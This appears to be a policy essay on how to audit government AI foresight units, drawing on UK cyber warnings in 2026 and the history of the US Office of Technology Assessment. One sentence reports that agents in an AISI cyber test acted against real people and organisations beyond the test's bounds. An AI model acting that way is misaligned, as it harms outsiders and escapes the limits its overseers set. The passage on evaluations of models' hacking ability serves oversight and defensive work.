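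Advice can also drift towards what the leader wants to hear, often without anyone lying, as officials learn which findings get them a meeting. They may play down a danger for a prime minister who wants growth, or play it up for one who is preparing a G20 safety agreement, as Burnham was in November. AISI's letter doesn't read like an example of this, because its directors twice admitted how uncertain they were, at a time when a bolder letter would have been more welcome. A unit can make the pressure easier to resist by answering the same questions every quarter, keeping its drafts, and adding a line for any senior researcher who disagrees with the conclusion.

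## Judging whether a unit gives useful warning

An accurate warning about AI can still be useless if it comes after ministers have set the budget or leaves them unsure what to do. An auditor therefore has to ask several questions about each warning and look at many warnings together. The British government's 2026 cyber warnings did fairly well on direction and timing, but there is little evidence of how many businesses acted on them.

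### Five questions for an auditor

| Question | What to check | Why a good answer isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Was the warning right? | Whether such events happen about as often as the unit's probabilities imply | A unit that warns about everything will have warned about every disaster |
| Was it early enough? | The time between warning and harm, compared with the time people needed to prepare | The earliest warnings usually have the least evidence behind them |
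| Was it clear enough to act on? | Whether readers could tell what might happen, to whom, by when and what to do | A clear warning can be wrong |
| Did anyone act on it? | Decisions and spending that would not have happened anyway | Ministers sometimes follow bad advice and ignore good advice |
| Was it worth its cost? | The cost of the unit and the precautions, false alarms included, against the damage avoided | Nobody can observe damage that didn't happen |

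If people act on a warning, they may prevent the event that would have proved it right. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could not handle the new date. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. Some countries that prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests part of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already fixed.

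An auditor can partly solve this problem by checking what happened to people who ignored the warning. If half the hospitals in a region upgraded their systems and attackers then broke into several of the others, the warning was probably right. The comparison isn't perfect, because hospitals that act on warnings may be better run in other ways.

Judging warnings in groups also helps. Suppose a unit issued 20 warnings in three years, gave each event a 30% chance, and six of the events happened. Its probabilities were about right, even though 14 of the events did not happen. If two other serious events happened without a warning, the unit warned of six out of eight. The auditor should then look more closely at the two events the unit missed and at the 14 that did not happen, since ministers may have prevented some of those.

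### When a precaution is worth taking

Weather forecasters have long used a simple calculation, the cost-loss rule, to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution such as gritting a road. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the event has probability p. Doing nothing costs pL on average, while the precaution costs C whether or not the event happens. The precaution is therefore worth taking when:

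p > C/L

For example, suppose the government could spend £50 million to secure hospital computers against an attack that would do £2 billion of damage. The threshold is 50/2,000, or 2.5%. If a unit says the chance of such an attack is between 5% and 15%, the minister should spend the money, whichever end of the range is right. But if the only effective precaution were to replace the computers for £500 million, the threshold would be 25%, and the same warning wouldn't justify it.

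The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The precaution works completely. If it would prevent only half the damage, the threshold in the £50 million example doubles to 5%.
- It has no other benefits. If better security also saved £20 million by stopping ordinary attacks, the net cost would be £30 million and the threshold 1.5%.
- The probability covers the whole time the precaution lasts. A 1% chance each year is too low to justify protection that lasts one year, but over five years it adds up to almost 5%.
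- The minister has to decide now. If a better test will be ready in a month and an attack before then is very unlikely, waiting may be cheaper.
- Money measures the harm well, and the government can bear the loss. For deaths, or damage that nobody can repair, a minister might reasonably pay more than the average loss.

The rule becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If an AI disaster would cost £1 trillion, a £50 million precaution is worth taking if the chance of that disaster is at least one in 20,000. No foresight unit can tell one in 20,000 from one in 200,000, so the result would depend almost entirely on a guess.

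An auditor can use the same rule to value a warning. Suppose the minister in the hospital example already thought the chance of an attack was 5%, and the unit raised that to 15%. The minister would have spent the £50 million anyway and still wouldn't spend the £500 million, so the warning changed nothing, even if it was right. If the unit had instead raised the minister's estimate from 1% to 10%, and 10% was correct, the minister would have spent £50 million on a precaution worth £200 million on average. The gain of £150 million is more than twice AISI's annual budget.

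### The British cyber warnings of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking ability and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

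AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The simulated network had no security team and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis, then technology secretary and security minister, used these results in an open letter to business leaders. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, rehearse for an attack, get certified under Cyber Essentials (a government scheme for basic protections) and sign up for free alerts from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

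| Date in 2026 | What officials said or observed |
|---|---|
| 15 April | Ministers warn businesses that AI is making skilled attacks easier |
| June | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance says AI will transform cyber operations within months |
| 22 September | Software makers are fixing flaws at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks is visible |
| 3 November | The NCSC warns of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months |
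| 24 November | The NCSC reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| 1 December | The NCSC responds to two models passing AISI's hardest cyber test |

#### What officials foresaw

The ministers were right that attacks would increase and that criminals would look for weak defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined software originally written for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. These tools let them work faster, search more thoroughly and spend less. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

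The Mythos result suggested only part of this. AISI had found a large jump in the best closed model, while the autumn attacks mostly needed cheaper models and old weaknesses. Some critics had already questioned the attention on Mythos, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. That makes Mythos less special but strengthens the ministers' case that other companies would soon have similar models.

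AISI detected the jump quickly but hadn't predicted it, since Mythos Preview did much better than the institute's own trend implied. Rapid detection is valuable, but an auditor should count it separately from foresight.

The letter was clearer about what to do than about the danger. The ministers gave no probability or date, saying only that progress would be rapid "over the next year", so nobody can give the warning a Brier score. They also wrote that model capabilities were doubling every four months, without explaining that AISI's measure is the length of cyber tasks.

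The vagueness did less harm than it might have, because the advice was cheap to follow. If certification and the related repairs cost a small company £5,000 and a successful attack would cost it £200,000, certification is worth the money when it prevents an attack that had more than a 2.5% chance of happening. The ministers could justify that advice without a precise forecast, though they would have needed one to ask companies to replace all their old systems.

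The NCSC was more precise in November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency considers it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. On the government's standard scale, "highly likely" means a probability of 80–90%. An auditor could score that forecast after settling what counts as AI-powered and whether "by 2028" includes that year.

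#### How long the warning time was

The rise began in September, so the April letter gave businesses about four and a half to five and a half months of warning. A company that needed three months to replace vulnerable software could have finished in time if it had started immediately. The Five Eyes alert gave them two to four months.

The November warning came after the rise had begun. On 3 November the NCSC said incidents could increase in the coming months, and three weeks later it said an increase had been under way since September. Officials were probably waiting for enough incident reports to be sure. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that no increase comparable to the surge in software fixes was visible yet. The government learned of the new models' abilities within days, but took roughly two to three months to report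 the change in real attacks. Faster incident reporting might now be more useful than faster model testing.

#### What people did with the warning

It is hard to say how much of the money the government committed to cyber defence in 2026 was due to the warnings. In September, Narayan listed £210 million to protect public services, £90 million over three years for the wider economy, and £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. But ministers had already published the £210 million plan in January, before AISI tested Mythos Preview.

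Later spending is easier to connect to the warnings. In its November review, the NCSC announced £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. In a separate project, officials used frontier AI to search live government systems and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. This search is the best evidence of a practical result, because officials need to find weaknesses before they can fix them.

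The government was slower with some of its own basic work. In May, a month after ministers told businesses to deal with outdated software, DSIT's top official wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee to revise the dates for five of the committee's recommendations. One of these, measuring how much outdated technology the government uses, was delayed until the autumn. Mian (2026), in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, blamed limited resources and reorganisation. A unit can't protect departments that lack the staff to follow its advice, so the delay doesn't show that AISI's warning was unclear.

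#### What nobody can know

Nobody can tell how many attacks the April letter prevented. The number of reports rose in the autumn, but attacks that failed against newly updated systems may have gone unreported.

An auditor could still use monthly figures for Cyber Essentials certificates and registrations for NCSC alerts to see whether either rose after 15 April. The auditor could then compare companies that signed up in May with similar ones that waited until November. If both groups suffered equally, the advice probably didn't help much. If registrations never rose, the advice may have been good but the letter was a poor way to deliver it.

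Officials faced the same problem again in December. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten AISI's hardest simulated network. Following this advice is much harder than getting a basic certificate, especially for a hospital that has to check each update before installing it. The government should start collecting figures now on who follows the advice, while it can still measure a baseline.

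### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress technical advice for more than two decades, which makes it one of the few foresight bodies whose whole record an auditor can examine. Congress created it in 1972 because legislators felt outmatched by the president's experts. Its job was to give "early indications" of a technology's likely benefits and harms.

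According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office started with 42 staff in 1974, and for its last decade Congress limited it to 143 employees. It relied heavily on contractors for specialist knowledge. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995 ($33.4 million in 2019 prices). It produced about 750 publications, roughly 35 a year, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full studies.

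#### Governance by both parties

Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director for up to six years. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The office set out policy options but didn't recommend one, which made its work easier for both parties to use.

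Even so, critics accused the office of bias, mainly over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The office doubted the technology would work as promised. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls in general but said some of the office's staff had wanted to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later said the office had simply reported what it found.

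The United States never built the shield Reagan described. This fits the office's doubts but doesn't prove them right, because Congress also limited funding, and the office's own work may have contributed to that decision.

#### Speed and closure

The most common complaint was that studies took too long. Participants in a 2018 workshop said reports could take 18 months or more because the studies were broad and peer review was rigorous. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said too many reports came out well after Congress had made its decision. The office tried to make up for the delays with testimony, briefings and short memos, but in its early years some critics had complained that it produced too many short analyses.

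Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, promising a smaller government, and closed the office the following year. The cut saved $22 million a year and eliminated about 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). Supporters of the closure argued mainly that other bodies already did similar work. Ron Packard, the congressman who led the argument for closing it, also said the office had "done a good job". A compromise to keep about 140 of the jobs inside the Congressional Research Service failed.

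The office closed even though its board had members from both parties. In the office's final year, the House never formally appointed its board members, so only the senators remained. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described the office as widely praised for impartial advice.

#### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office just by funding it. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

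Instead, Congress gradually rebuilt some of the office's work inside its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO began with a small trial study of biometric border checks in 2002 and had completed 16 technology assessments by 2019. That year, GAO had 49 analysts in a new science and technology team and planned to expand it to 140, about the size of the office Congress had closed 24 years earlier.

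A separate review for Congress recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating an office for a congressional science adviser. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* explains that the adviser's staff would help Congress absorb technical advice. This suggests that Congress lacked people who could use good studies as well as the studies themselves.

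### What carries over to AI

Studies as slow as the Office of Technology Assessment's would be a far bigger problem in AI. At AISI's recent five-month doubling time, the length of cyber tasks a model can complete would grow about twelvefold in 18 months. A long study could still be useful for questions that change slowly, such as who should pay when an AI system causes an accident. For test results, the office's short memos are a better example to follow than its full assessments.

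It still makes sense for a unit to set out options without choosing one, and to let both parties help choose its questions. A British unit could agree its annual questions with a parliamentary committee that includes opposition MPs. If the committee asks in January how well AI can find software flaws, its members will find it harder to call the answer biased in June. But the committee shouldn't have to approve urgent warnings, because the unit can't wait for a meeting when a new model breaks into networks.

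The complaint about duplication threatens a foresight unit more than it may seem. The law barred the Office of Technology Assessment from running laboratories, so its critics could plausibly say that others could read the same evidence. AISI has a stronger defence because it runs its own tests on models that few outsiders can access. If it lost that access, a minister looking for savings could point out that companies and nonprofits also test models.

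Closing an AI unit would also do damage faster than closing the old office did. Congress could still use many of the office's reports years later, but an AI unit's test results go out of date within months, and its specialists would quickly find other jobs.

### Who has checked the units?

The National Audit Office, which examines British government spending, doesn't appear to have audited AISI, but parliamentary committees have reviewed its position. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 MPs found the institute couldn't get some developers' models for testing before release, and asked the next government to name any developers that had refused. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work and said the UK would have to keep, fund and constantly refresh its expertise.

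Neither committee compared AISI's warnings with what happened later. Scrutiny has also been difficult to arrange. When AISI finally offered the Business and Trade Committee (2026) a September meeting date, it fell in the party conference recess, when the MPs were unavailable.

AISI has been more open about its own mistakes. In 2026, agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the relevant testing, published its findings and began to add real-time monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and stronger isolation.

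The European Court of Auditors reviewed the EU's AI policies in May 2024, before the AI Office had begun most of its work. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the office's work by August 2028, but the office is part of the Commission, so someone independent should check the result. In the United States, the most visible scrutiny of CAISI has come from members of Congress who asked why its reports had stopped. GAO would be well placed to examine the centre because it has auditing powers and technology analysts.

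An auditor will need to know what each unit said before the outcome was clear. A unit could send the auditor a dated, confidential copy of every warning on the day of issue, including its probability and main reasons. For AISI, this would cover the private advice behind public documents such as the de Zoete and Burnikell letter of 29 November. Sending the copies would take almost no effort, and nobody could later select only the successful predictions for review.

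### Do these units mainly reassure people?

Critics argue that a testing institute can reassure the public without making it much safer. AISI can't stop a dangerous model, but people may assume that someone can when ministers say that world-leading experts test the most powerful models. False reassurance is most dangerous when ministers use the institute as a reason not to pass laws.

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, made a version of this argument in the Commons. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, she said that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister began by pointing to existing law and regulation.

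The Grok case is good evidence that testing isn't enough to protect people, but weaker evidence that AISI failed. Even if the institute had predicted every one of the images, it couldn't have held back the release. To some extent, blaming AISI confuses predicting harm with preventing it, and ministers encourage this mistake when they present a testing body as a form of protection.

Defenders of these units can also point out that developers have fixed weaknesses AISI found, and that without the institute ministers would have depended on Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview in April. Kendall and Jarvis reassured businesses that AISI gave the government a "robust assessment" of the technology. But they also wrote that government action alone wouldn't be enough and told every company to improve its own defences, which would have made companies that followed the advice safer.

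The government could test the reassurance argument by asking businesses whether they think AISI approves models before release, and whether that belief affects what they spend on security. AISI could also publish how many serious weaknesses it reports to developers each year and how many of those they fix before release. Fixes for 45 out of 50 would be good evidence that AISI protects people, but if developers fixed only five, ministers would have a strong reason to give someone the power to delay a release.
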